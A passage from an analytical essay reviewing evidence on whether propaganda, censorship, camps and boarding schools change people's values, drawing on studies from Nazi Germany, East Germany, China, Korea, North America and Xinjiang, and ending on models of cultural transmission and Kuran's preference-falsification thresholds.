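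Opinion polls are not much better evidence. In May 2026 the state-owned pollster VCIOM asked 1,200 older pupils about the "Conversations", and 84 per cent viewed them positively. Pupils have obvious reasons to tell a state pollster that. A sociologist at the independent Levada Center suggested another explanation, that they may just enjoy doing something with their friends. Even pupils who do like the lessons may not accept what they teach.

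The views of today's young adults can't settle the question either. SWP reports that Russians aged 18 to 24 are the most critical of the war and the least interested in it. Most of them left school before the lessons began or soon afterwards, so their scepticism is a reason for the programme rather than a result of it. Some of the programme's voluntary organisations cite recruits as evidence instead. More than 11,000 former members of the Youth Army, a military youth movement, have reportedly volunteered to fight in Ukraine, but teenagers who join a military movement were probably already more willing to fight.

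The programme's design makes a study like the Chinese one very difficult. Every Russian region introduced the "Conversations" on the same day, a few months after the invasion and a wave of new censorship, so researchers can't compare pupils who had them with similar pupils who didn't. Preschools started at different times, but the gap was only about a year, officials chose the pilot sites, and three-year-olds are too young to survey usefully about patriotism.

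Opinions about the likely outcome differ. The Economist's article says few people take the indoctrination seriously. *Tomorrow's young soldiers*, from a Danish research institute, says success is far from guaranteed, partly because children and their parents differ in their values, but it also says this generation could become more loyal to the regime than its parents. The children who started "Kind Games" in 2026 will reach adulthood around 2040, and researchers will need to question them somewhere they can answer safely.

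## How much does control of news and entertainment change what people value?

Most people leave school before they are twenty, so a government that wants to shape adults has to reach them through newspapers, broadcasts and, more recently, the internet. Controlling these can help a ruler in four ways. Propaganda may change people's private beliefs or values. It may instead deter them by showing that the government is too strong to oppose. Entertainment may distract them from politics, or make life pleasant enough that they complain less. Censorship may keep them from hearing rival views and comparing them with the official one.

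### German radio before and after 1933

German radio carried little politics until about 1929. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler, then began to broadcast news that favoured them and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the transmitters. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this change of control to test how much the broadcasts mattered.

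The researchers compared districts by the strength of their radio signal, rather than comparing radio owners with non-owners, because owners tended to be richer and more urban. They calculated each district's signal from the position and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land. Suppose two similar districts lie 60 kilometres from a transmitter, one on a plain and the other behind a ridge. If the Nazi vote rises by 14 points on the plain and 16 points behind the ridge, the researchers would attribute the 2-point difference to radio. This assumes that the ridge did not affect the vote in any other way. Places with good reception had not voted differently before radio became political, which supports that assumption.

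While the Weimar governments controlled radio news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places where people could hear the broadcasts. The party's national share still rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in 1930, so radio did not come close to stopping the party. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasts had reversed the effect by the election of March 1933. Votes that shift this quickly probably reflect opinions about parties and leaders more than lasting values.

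Adena and colleagues then looked at how ordinary people treated Jews once the Nazis were in power. They used evidence such as letters to *Der Stürmer*, a fiercely anti-Semitic newspaper, and deportations, which often began with a denunciation. Radio increased hostile acts where anti-Semitism had a long history and reduced them where it had been weak. The researchers judged this history partly by whether a town had massacred its Jews during the Black Death.

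It isn't clear why the broadcasts backfired in those places. Listeners who got on well with Jewish neighbours may have decided that the radio was lying about them, and then trusted it less on everything else. Or people who already disliked the Nazis may have learned from the radio how far the government meant to go, and become more careful not to help it. The study compares places, not individuals, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures what people did rather than what they believed, and a few eager people could have written many of the letters. Radio may therefore have encouraged people who already hated Jews to act on that hatred without making many others anti-Semitic.

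Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas found a similar split in Ukraine, where some people near the border could receive Russian television before the 2014 elections. The broadcasts won votes for pro-Russian parties among people who already leaned towards Russia, but pushed strongly pro-Western viewers the other way.

### The argument that propaganda rarely persuades

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such results are typical. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. If listeners had routinely lost out by believing what others told them, he reasons, they would have evolved to stop listening, and human communication would have broken down. So people must filter what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and wishes them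 well.

Broadcasters have difficulty getting past these checks. They can't answer each listener's objections, as an AI in conversation could, and few listeners have a personal reason to trust them. Listeners can still compare the message with what they already believe, so mass persuasion mostly succeeds when the two agree. Mercier acknowledges that whole populations have repeated absurd official claims, but he thinks they often did so because it was safe or useful, or because the claim justified something they wanted to do anyway.

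The historian Ian Kershaw had reached a similar conclusion about Nazi propaganda in a 1983 essay. He thought it worked best when it built on values and prejudices that many Germans already had, such as national pride, fear of communism and the wish for a strong leader. It worked much less well against established loyalties, for example among factory workers and practising Catholics. It also could not hide bad news for long, and after the defeat at Stalingrad many Germans stopped believing official reports about the war. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert later compared places where Hitler gave campaign speeches between 1927 and 1933 with similar places where he did not, and found that his appearances had very little effect on the vote.

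This view can be stretched to fit almost any result, because after a message succeeds, a critic can always find some existing belief it could have appealed to. The argument is therefore testable only if researchers measure people's earlier views separately. Adena and colleagues did that using events from before radio existed, and their results on anti-Semitism support Mercier and Kershaw well. The 1930 and 1933 elections fit less neatly, because the same districts responded to opposite messages within three years. Perhaps each broadcast reached a different group of voters who were inclined to agree with it, but the voting figures can't confirm that.

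### Propaganda as a display of power

The political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed in 2015 that much propaganda signals a government's strength, which could explain why governments spend so much on it even if it persuades few people. Filling every channel with the same dull message takes money and organisation, which a weak government may not have. Citizens who see the message everywhere can conclude that the government is strong, even if they laugh at it. Huang's example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state news programme broadcast across China at seven every evening, which many Chinese people dislike.

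His first evidence came from students taking compulsory political education at a Chinese university. Those who knew the material better were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they thought the government was better able to keep order and were less willing to take part in dissent. Abandoned Footnotes (2015), a blog whose writer favours the signalling theory, welcomed the study but noted that his own students strongly resist the idea, finding it hard to accept that other people don't believe what they are told.

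Cautious students may simply study harder, so Huang followed up with an experiment, published in 2018 as *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*. In April 2016 he recruited 598 people through a Chinese website for paid online tasks and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. A third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed the state broadcaster's New Year gala, which Chinese internet users had widely mocked. The control group read nothing.

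All three messages were real, and they lowered people's opinions of China and its government by an average of about 4 points across five questions, each scored from 0 to 100. Willingness to join a protest also fell by about 7 points. No subgroup became more favourable to the regime, not even people who had said beforehand that the country needed a strong government.

The poem damaged opinion most. The gala report did hardly any damage, but it still seemed to make people less willing to protest. The gala result matters because the other two messages might have frightened people directly. An editorial denouncing a critic is close to a threat, but the gala report only made a silly claim about a variety show. However, the result for the gala alone is only borderline significant, and Huang asked about protest just after people had read the messages, so how they would act months later is unknown.

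People may also protest less because they think the propaganda has worked on everybody else. *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022) found that propaganda can control dissent more effectively by affecting what people think others believe than by influencing each person directly. Someone who privately rejects the message but expects their neighbours to believe it has good reason not to protest.

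Deterrence of this kind makes people conform outwardly but may weaken their private support. Huang points out that it helps a government in the short run but leaves it vulnerable if its power falters, because people think less of it and then have less reason to fear it.

### Propaganda that people enjoy

Huang studied crude messages, but governments can make better ones. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, by Zhang and Liu (2025), describes how official narratives in China now appear in films, songs, video clips and games, which people may choose for fun. For Zhang and Liu, how common this is and how well it wins people over are open questions.

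There is some experimental evidence that propaganda can persuade people. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports that people who watched stirring nationalist videos from China became more hostile to foreigners, and that the change was still there five to seven days later. They were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. National feeling is closer to a value than an opinion about officials is. But resentment of Japan was already common in China, so the videos were probably strengthening a feeling that many viewers already had. A week is also a very short test of whether the change lasts.

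### West German television in the East

East Germany's government could not keep rival broadcasts out. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, and many scholars later credited those broadcasts with undermining communism. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested that claim using the district of Dresden, which hills and distance largely cut off from the western signal.

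The data came from the official youth research institute, which surveyed 3,564 people, most in their teens or twenties, between November 1988 and February 1989. They filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, so they had less reason to hide their real views than in an interview. In Dresden 64 per cent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other seven districts.

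Viewers and non-viewers of West German television gave almost the same answers about the East German regime. That comparison is misleading because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared Dresden with other districts, then adjusted for the people in Dresden who did manage to watch. The share of viewers was about 67 percentage points higher outside Dresden, so a gap of about 0.14 points between districts in attachment to East Germany implies an effect of roughly 0.2 points on people who watched only because they could receive the broadcasts.

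Contrary to the West's hopes, watching West German television made young people more attached to East Germany, more convinced by Marxism-Leninism and more likely to say they agreed with how the government used its power. Each answer rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller describe as an 11 to 15 per cent increase in support.

Western programmes may have put viewers off capitalism by showing unemployment and crime, or they may have offered an escape from a dull life. The second explanation has more support. Viewers were 0.4 points more satisfied with their leisure on a five-point scale, a clear effect. They were only slightly less attached to West Germany, and that difference could have been due to chance.

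People's behaviour fits the survey. In 1988 residents of Dresden filed 16.4 new applications to leave the country per 1,000 people, more than twice the average for the eight districts. East Berlin had the second-highest rate despite good reception of western television, so television was not the only influence. But within the Dresden district, counties without western television averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 people between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception.

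The small East German town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and when the authorities ordered its removal, the mayor and local party officials objected. They reported that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. They wanted to keep the dish, so they may have exaggerated. In August 1988 the party leadership lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes.

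There is another possible explanation besides distraction. People in Dresden knew that nearly everyone else could watch western programmes, and they complained about missing out, so some of the gap may reflect their irritation rather than any benefit to viewers elsewhere. In a country where nobody had western television, its absence might have bothered people less.

Either way, the contentment didn't save the government, which lost power within a year of the survey. Western television doesn't seem to have caused its fall. According to The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, Kern later compared counties with and without western reception and found no support for the common view that western television contributed to the protests of 1989. Meeting West Germans in person may have mattered more. After 1972, West Germans could visit some East German districts more easily than others,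 and people in the districts that received more visits protested more in 1989 and held values further from the official ones.

### What Beijing students did with an open internet

East Germans could watch western news but preferred the entertainment. A later experiment in China separated having access to rival news from reading it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing a way around the "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites such as those of the BBC and The New York Times.

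Researchers recruited 1,807 students from two universities in late 2015 and set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass internet censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to a fast tool of this kind for 18 months. Only 55 per cent of the students who received just this access activated it, while 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a video service activated theirs. Those who used the tool spent their time on sites such as Google and YouTube, and almost none of it on blocked news.

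For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. In the first two months they sent newsletters that listed foreign news sites and explained how their coverage differed, but these had no visible effect. They then offered US$2.50 for each correct answer to four quiz questions that students could easily answer from the front page of The New York Times's Chinese edition. Students began to read it, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free access ran out, about 23 per cent of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

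The students seem to have shown little interest earlier because they underestimated how much they were missing. Fear doesn't explain it very well, since most of them used the tool to look at pornography at least once, even though the researchers had told them it recorded their browsing. More than 99 per cent of them also knew about censorship. As Yang told the American Economic Association, people have treated censorship as a matter of supply, but demand for information matters as well.

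By April 2017 the encouraged students with access differed from the others in many of their views:

| Outcome | Difference from students who had not read the blocked news |
|---|---|
| Trust in the central government (0–10) | 1.58 points lower |
| Satisfaction with its economic performance (0–10) | 1.25 points lower |
| Satisfaction with its political performance (0–10) | 1.31 points lower |
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | 0.9 percentage points lower |
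| Plan to apply to a graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points more likely |
| Protesting or voting in local elections | No measurable change |

Across all outcomes combined, the typical encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile of the whole group to the 55th. A quarter of the original participants had dropped out by then, though at similar rates in each group. Other students received the same newsletters and quizzes without the tool, and their views hardly changed, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the shift.

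Most of these are beliefs about how well the government performs, as in the study of China's textbooks. But the students also became more likely to think that living in a democracy is important, which is a value. They had apparently picked up some of the newspaper's general outlook along with its facts, since their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market turned out too gloomy and their forecasts for American growth became less accurate.

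### Why silence may work better than argument

The Beijing experiment is evidence against the idea that mass media can only tell people what they already think. The students who had viewed the government most favourably changed the most. That may be partly because their views had further to shift, and Chen and Yang advise caution about comparing subgroups. Still, a newspaper that these students had shown no interest in reading changed their minds on subjects they had heard about all their lives.

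Mercier's account of how people filter messages is compatible with Chen and Yang's findings. The students learned of events that Chinese media had left out and came to trust foreign news more as they read it, which is roughly how a careful listener should treat a useful new source. Mercier's doubts about mass persuasion apply best where people already know the rival view, as most German adults did in 1933. Chen and Yang estimate that exposure changed the answers of about 45 per cent of the students who had not already held a given critical view. A comparable estimate for Fox News in the United States, where voters had plenty of other channels, is 3 to 8 per cent.

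Censorship bypasses people's judgment by keeping reports from reaching them. The students knew that the government hid things but still could not fully correct for it. A state can therefore maintain its citizens' views for a long time without being persuasive, if it shaped those views first and few people look for other information.

That kind of control depends on people's lack of interest. Chen and Yang found that when one student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. They calculated that giving many more students access would not spread such news through the student population, but giving all of them the same encouragement would. The calculation assumes that the government would not react, though it almost certainly would.

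## What happens when people are cut off from their families and communities?

Censorship leaves people free to talk to their parents, priests and roommates, any of whom may contradict the official message. A state that puts people in camps or sends their children away to school can control whom they talk to as well as what they read. If they remain unconvinced during the isolation, rival influences can't explain the failure, though they might explain why people change their minds after it ends.

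### Thought reform in China's prisons

After the Chinese communists took power in 1949, they ran a programme called thought reform in universities, offices and prisons. It combined confession, in which people renounced their past, with re-education in communist doctrine. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton describes interviews he held in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons, 13 of them missionaries, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland.

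Officials often put a Westerner in a cell with Chinese prisoners who had already begun to reform. No letters came in or went out. His cellmates berated him day and night, and sometimes hit him, because his stubbornness held back the whole cell. The social psychologist Edgar Schein explains in *Brainwashing* (1960) that the prisoner had to look at his real past from "the people's standpoint" rather than invent crimes. An innocent letter about a trip through farmland, for example, became economic intelligence for the Americans. Once he started to see himself this way, his cellmates became friendly and supported him.

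Many prisoners came out shaken and confused. Five days after leaving China, a French doctor asked Lifton whether he was on the people's side or the imperialists'. But Lifton counted only one of the 25, a priest, as a true convert, and he heard of one or perhaps two more among scores of other released prisoners. When he followed up with many of them three or four years later, most judged communism more harshly than they had before their arrest.

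The prisoners had by then gone back to churches and families that mostly opposed communism, so they had some reason to sound more hostile to it than they were. Lifton also thought the experience had left unconscious traces of fear and guilt in all of them, a claim that is hard to check. Several told him prison had made them stronger and more sensitive to other people.

Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full treatment. Nearly all the successful cases came from one prison in Peking, where the staff were more skilled and motivated. Of the Americans who still showed communist influence on release, several later wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Several others wavered between the two sides, and a few still believed that they were guilty and that the communists had treated them leniently. The treatment could therefore change private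 belief, and occasionally the change lasted, but Schein thought this happened only to people who were already inclined that way.

Lifton's Chinese interviewees had all left the country, and he considered every one of them a failure of thought reform, so their accounts can't show how often it worked. The Hundred Flowers campaign is more informative. In the spring of 1957, the Communist Party invited intellectuals to criticise it. After a slow start, professors, students and even Party members attacked the Party's privileges and its campaigns, including thought reform.

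Two former students told Lifton that almost 90 per cent of students had belonged to the communist youth organisation. Yet students at Peking University covered a "Democratic Wall" with protests. Their doubts came partly from a speech in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. China's government had suppressed most of the details, but a student found the text in a library copy of the New York *Daily Worker*, a communist paper and the only American newspaper they could get.

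The Party tolerated the criticism for about a month and then turned on the critics, who quickly took back what they had said. Lifton concluded that thought reform builds up hidden resentment and works less well each time the authorities repeat it on the same person. He admitted he could not tell how many intellectuals had agreed with the critics. One of the two students guessed that about a third of his fellow students fully supported the crackdown, so the government evidently had real believers too.

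### American prisoners in Korea

During the Korean War of 1950–1953, North Korean and Chinese forces captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 2,730 died in the camps. The Chinese made their prisoners attend daily lectures and discussion groups, and told them that capitalists had tricked them into fighting. Men who cooperated received extra food, cigarettes and more freedom to move around.

Many prisoners cooperated. Some made radio broadcasts praising the Chinese or signed peace petitions, and of 78 men pressured to confess to germ warfare, 38 did. Estimates of the share who collaborated at least once run from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on what counts as collaboration. But Schein found virtually no ideological conversion. He thought most collaborators were trying to survive, or did not realise how the Chinese would use what they had signed.

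The camps isolated prisoners even though they lived together. The Chinese separated officers from the other men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, recruited informers and withheld most letters from home. Prisoners stopped trusting one another, and most withdrew into themselves.

In the Peking prison, by contrast, the newcomer lost his old companions but gained new ones who seemed to believe in what they were doing. The prisoners in Korea mostly got lectures, and these were poor. One lecturer told them that very few Americans owned a car. It seems that isolation makes people comply, but that they take up new beliefs mainly when they have new people to share them with. The comparison is rough, because the army holding the men in Korea had thousands of prisoners to manage, and its declassified records show that it largely gave up trying to convert them after mid-1951.

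When the war ended, 23 American prisoners refused to go home. Two changed their minds within the 90 days allowed, and military courts sent both to prison. The other 21, about one in 200 of the Americans who survived captivity, went to China with one Briton.

At least fifteen of the 21 had returned to the United States by 1966. Three more settled in Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Poland, and one died within months of reaching China. James Veneris stayed, worked in a steel mill and remained a dedicated communist until he died in 2004. The fate of the last man, Howard Adams, is unclear.

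The prisoners who refused to go home had not necessarily been converted. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed because of racial discrimination in America. Some others had informed on fellow prisoners and could expect a trial at home. Returning did not prove that a man had changed his mind either, since Richard Gordon reportedly still supported communism after he came back in 1958.

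The same caution applies to a far larger group on the other side. According to Chang's *The Hijacked War*, about two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners did not go home but went to Taiwan, where the Nationalists ruled after losing to the communists. Taiwan's government presented this as proof that the Chinese people rejected communism. But many of these men had earlier fought for the Nationalists, and Chang questions whether they chose freely.

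### How "brainwashing" outgrew the evidence

The American journalist Edward Hunter, who had worked for the CIA, popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, though according to Pick's *The history of brainwashing* he did not coin it. Hunter described a process that turned people into living puppets without leaving any visible sign. He then seemed to be proved right when American prisoners in the Korean War confessed to germ warfare and 21 American prisoners refused to go home.

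In Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America*, Timothy Melley, a professor of English, thinks the idea of brainwashing met a need to explain why anybody would become a communist. The CIA took the idea seriously enough to look for its own method of mind control. Starting in 1953, it tested LSD, hypnosis and electric shocks for more than ten years, often on people without their consent, and found nothing that worked as Hunter had described.

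Researchers who studied the communists' methods were much less alarmed than the public. Wolff and Hinkle wrote in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination* that the evidence did not support many of the public's speculations. Schein concluded that the methods were neither new nor irresistible. The public took a signature obtained from a hungry, frightened man as evidence of his beliefs, and assumed that any change would outlast his captivity.

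The historian Rebecca Lemov, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), argues that brainwashing is real and works on emotions more than on ideas. Her best-known example is Patricia Hearst, a newspaper heiress whom left-wing radicals kidnapped in 1974 and who then helped them rob a bank. Lemov says Hearst had to actually become one of their soldiers rather than just pretend to be one.

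The line between outward conformity and private belief may not be sharp, since someone who has to play a part every hour for months may lose track of what she really thinks. But Hearst went back to a conventional life after her arrest and imprisonment, much as most of Lifton's Westerners returned to their old views. The evidence supports brainwashing if the word means a deep change that depends on constant pressure, but there is very little evidence that captors can reliably make such a change permanent.

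### Indigenous children in the United States and Canada

Adults released from prison can go back to people who remember what they used to believe, but a child who leaves home at six may have much less to go back to. The governments of the United States and Canada relied on this when they sent Indigenous children to boarding schools, many of them run by churches.

The officials behind boarding schools for Indigenous children in the United States and Canada stated their aims openly. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle boarding school in Pennsylvania in 1879, wanted to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". In 1883 Canada's prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told parliament that a child who lived at home while attending school would learn to read and write but keep his parents' habits and way of thinking. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran Canada's Indian department,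 said in 1920 that he meant to continue until the country had absorbed every Indian.

Staff at Indian boarding schools cut the children's hair, gave them English names and often punished them for speaking their own languages. Some children did not see their parents for years. The *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) lists 417 federal schools in the United States and another 1,025 institutions with similar aims. The government spent $23.3 billion on the system between 1871 and 1969, according to OPB's *Interior Dept. concludes 3-year probe of Indian boarding schools* (2024).

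Newland's investigation confirmed that at least 973 children died while attending the federal schools. The records are incomplete, and later that year the Washington Post counted more than 3,100. In Canada, about 150,000 children went to residential schools, the last of which closed in the 1990s. In 2015 its Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which had taken testimony from thousands of former pupils, documented about 3,200 deaths and called the system cultural genocide.

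In a 2016 article, the economist Donna Feir used national survey data to estimate how the Canadian schools affected the pupils who survived. She found that former pupils were on average more likely to have finished high school and to have a job than similar Indigenous people who had not attended. They also had weaker ties to Indigenous culture and were, for example, less likely to take part in traditional activities. Matthew Gregg (2018) found a similar pattern across American reservations. Those that had sent a larger share of children to boarding school in the early twentieth century had higher incomes in 2000, and more of their residents spoke only English.

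On these measures, the schools achieved part of what their founders wanted. But officials did not choose pupils at random, so some of the differences may reflect which families and reservations they took children from. Surveys also leave out everyone who died young, which makes the schools look better than they were. Jobs and diplomas also don't show what former pupils valued. They might have worked for wages because they had come to admire the settlers' way of life, or because the schools had left them unable to live in any other way.

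Religious affiliation comes closer to measuring belief. In the 2021 census, far more Indigenous Canadians said they were Christian than said they followed a traditional spirituality. However, missionaries had converted many communities before the residential schools opened, so the schools were not the only cause.

The founders of the boarding schools failed completely in their larger aim, which was to make Indigenous peoples disappear as separate peoples. In the United States, the number of people recorded as American Indian in the census rose from about 520,000 in 1960 to nearly 1.9 million in 1990, much faster than births could explain. The sociologist Joane Nagel attributes much of the rise to people who had previously identified as something else, and links it to the political activism of the 1960s and 1970s. She also notes that the boarding schools helped make this activism possible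 by bringing together children from many tribes and teaching them English, a common language in which they could later organise.

Many of those who reclaimed an Indian identity had never attended the schools, and some had only distant Indian ancestry, so the census does not show that former pupils returned to their parents' values. Languages have been much harder to revive than identity. In 2021 only about 13 per cent of Indigenous people in Canada could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. The number of speakers had fallen since 2016, although more of the speakers had learned the language as a second language.

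### Xinjiang since 2017

China's government has used both camps and boarding schools in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. From 2017 it detained people there without trial, and outside estimates of the number usually start at about a million.

Leaked documents show that the camps were meant to change people as well as hold them. A 2017 directive from the region's security chief told staff to prevent escapes, encourage inmates to repent and confess, and score them on their ideological progress. Inmates could phone relatives once a week and video call them once a month. A leaked list from Karakax county gives officials' reasons for detaining particular people, including wearing a veil, growing a beard, applying for a passport and having too many children. Officials also considered how religious a detainee's family was when deciding on release.

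In 2022 the researcher Adrian Zenz published police files that a hacker had obtained. He calculated from them that the authorities in one mostly Uyghur county were holding more than 12 per cent of adults in camps or prisons in 2017 and 2018.

The UN human rights office published its own assessment in August 2022. It interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. Former detainees described long hours of Chinese lessons and patriotic songs, and said that guards forbade them to pray or speak their own language. About two-thirds reported what the office considered torture or other ill-treatment. The office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

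China's government rejects this and says the camps were vocational training centres where people influenced by extremism learned Chinese, the law and a trade. It points to deadly attacks by Uyghur militants before 2017 and says there have been none since. In December 2019 the regional governor announced that all the trainees had "graduated". The attacks were real, but the list from Karakax is hard to reconcile with a programme aimed only at violent extremists, since applying for a passport is not a sign of extremism. Courts in the region have also sent very large numbers of people to ordinary prisons, so confinement continued after the camps ended.

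### Boarding schools in Xinjiang and Tibet

Zenz found in government statistics that the number of boarding pupils in Xinjiang rose from about 498,000 in 2017 to 880,500 in 2019. Some of these children had both parents in detention. The schools teach mainly in Chinese.

In Tibet, boarding is even more common. The Tibet Action Institute, a campaign group that works with Tibetan exiles, estimates that about three-quarters of Tibetan pupils aged 6 to 18 live at school, compared with about a fifth of pupils in China as a whole. In a 2025 report, it estimated the total at around a million, including some four- and five-year-olds, and collected accounts of children who were losing their Tibetan. Gyal Lo, a Tibetan education researcher who left China in 2020, says that two small girls in his family hardly spoke Tibetan at home after three months in a boarding preschool.

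Chinese officials reply that Tibetan families live far apart in the mountains, that parents choose to send their children to boarding school, and that the schools still teach Tibetan. Distance is a real problem, and rural boarding schools exist all over China. But campaigners report that officials have closed many village schools, which leaves parents with little choice.

Nobody can currently measure what these children, or the former detainees, privately believe. No independent pollster can work freely in Xinjiang or Tibet. Even a list experiment would depend on people trusting that their answers were anonymous, and officials in Xinjiang have stayed in people's homes and reported on their habits. Uyghurs abroad can speak more freely, but they are not typical, and many have relatives at home whom the authorities could punish. Mosque attendance, high or low, would also be poor evidence of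 belief. Nobody can yet test whether any change in their beliefs will last without the pressure, because the pressure has not ended.

### What isolation adds

Confining people makes them obey more completely than lessons or broadcasts do, and it denies them the kind of refuge that the Moriscos of Valencia had in their own villages. It can also do damage that lasts after they are freed. An adult can drop a doctrine after leaving prison, but a woman who lost her grandparents' language at six has still missed growing up with it, even if she relearns it at thirty.

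But taking away people's language or customs does not by itself give them the state's values. Many of the activists who revived Indian identity spoke only English. The few Westerners whom thought reform really converted came mostly from one Peking prison, where their cellmates probably did more to change them than confinement did.

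## How do people resist, and when does pressure backfire?

Few governments can put a whole population in camps or boarding schools, so most children who hear the official doctrine in class go home to parents who may disagree with it. *Nation Building and AI* (Fouka and Reich, 2024) describes theoretical work in which such families keep their children out of school, counter the lessons at home, or protest. Protest sometimes works. In 2012, the Hong Kong government shelved a planned school subject called "Moral and National Education" after demonstrations by people who saw it as pro-Chinese propaganda. Where protest is too dangerous, parents can still teach their own values in private.

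### How values survive at home

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how parents pass on their values. A share q of people have trait a, which could be a religion or any other lasting preference, and everyone else has trait b. Each child has one parent, who tries to pass on their own trait. Parents with trait a succeed with probability d_a, and parents with trait b with probability d_b. If a parent fails, the child copies someone picked at random from the whole population.

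| Parent's trait | Share of parents | Chance that the child has trait a |
|---|---|---|
| a | q | d_a + (1 − d_a)q |
| b | 1 − q | (1 − d_b)q |

Multiplying each group's share by its chance and adding the results gives the share of the next generation with trait a:

q[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_b)q = q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

If both groups of parents succeed equally often, the last term is zero and the share stays the same, because random copying reproduces the existing mix. A group grows only if its parents succeed more often than the other group's.

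Bisin and Verdier assume that parents judge their children's lives by their own values and so want their children to share them. Parents in a small minority try harder to pass on their values than parents in a large majority, who can leave most of this work to teachers and neighbours who probably share theirs. Suppose each group's parents succeed at a rate equal to the share of the population that disagrees with them, and the remaining children copy someone at random. Parents in a minority of 20 per cent then succeed with 80 per cent of their children, while majority parents succeed with only 20 per cent. The minority grows to 29.6 per cent of the population in one generation and 38.1 per cent in two. As it grows, its parents try less hard, and it stops growing at 50 per cent. A group whose parents cared less would settle at a lower share but would not disappear.

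Bisin, Topa and Verdier extended the model to more than two groups in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions* (2009). They found that a population with a single culture is generally unstable, and that the groups that last are those least tolerant of other people's traits. This seems plausible, since parents who don't mind what their children believe have little reason to resist a school.

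The survival of real minorities only weakly supports the model. Bisin and Verdier acknowledge in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that economists developed much of this theory because ethnic and religious traits had proved so resilient. The theory also depends on parents being able to make up for what their children no longer get elsewhere. Some parents need a priest or a congregation to teach their values well. They succeed less often as their group shrinks, so the group can die out. Something like this seems to have happened to many Soviet believers after the state closed their churches.

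### If the state controls everything outside the home

This variation on Bisin and Verdier's model does not come from their work. Suppose trait b is a dissenting view, and the state controls every influence on children outside the home. Children then become dissenters only if they have dissenting parents who persuade them, and all others adopt the official view. The dissenting share of each generation is therefore the previous generation's share multiplied by d_b, the probability that dissenting parents persuade their child.

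| Dissenting parents' success rate (d_b) | Dissent left after one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

If a state had total control outside the home, dissent could survive only by passing from parents to children. After three generations, or roughly 75 years, about as long as the Soviet Union lasted, nearly three-quarters of the dissent would remain if parents passed on their views about 90 per cent of the time, but only an eighth would remain if they succeeded half the time. For a tenth of it to last ten generations, about as long as Japan's Christians were in hiding, parents would have to succeed about 79 per cent of the time.

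The illustration keeps the success rate constant, but Bisin and Verdier expect parents to try harder as their group shrinks. Fear could lower the rate, because a parent may stay silent in case a child repeats something at school. The illustration also gives the state full control outside the home, which no real state has. Japan's hidden Christians, for example, could rely on their neighbours too.

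The calculation also assumes that nobody changes their mind after childhood, and that the children of loyal families never rebel. Both assumptions can fail badly. In the early 1990s, many Russians who had grown up as atheists said they now believed in God. The calculation doesn't allow for changes in the view itself either, and a view can keep its name while its content changes.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolts

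Adults who reject the official values usually don't say so in public. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this concealment, known as preference falsification, to explain why major revolutions surprise almost everybody. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A small rise in visible opposition, perhaps after a trivial event, can then bring down a government that seemed unshakeable.

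In Kuran's theory each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before that person will too. The threshold is lower for people who hate the government or find it painful to pretend, and higher for people who fear punishment. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe, and he illustrates it with a society of ten people:

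| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
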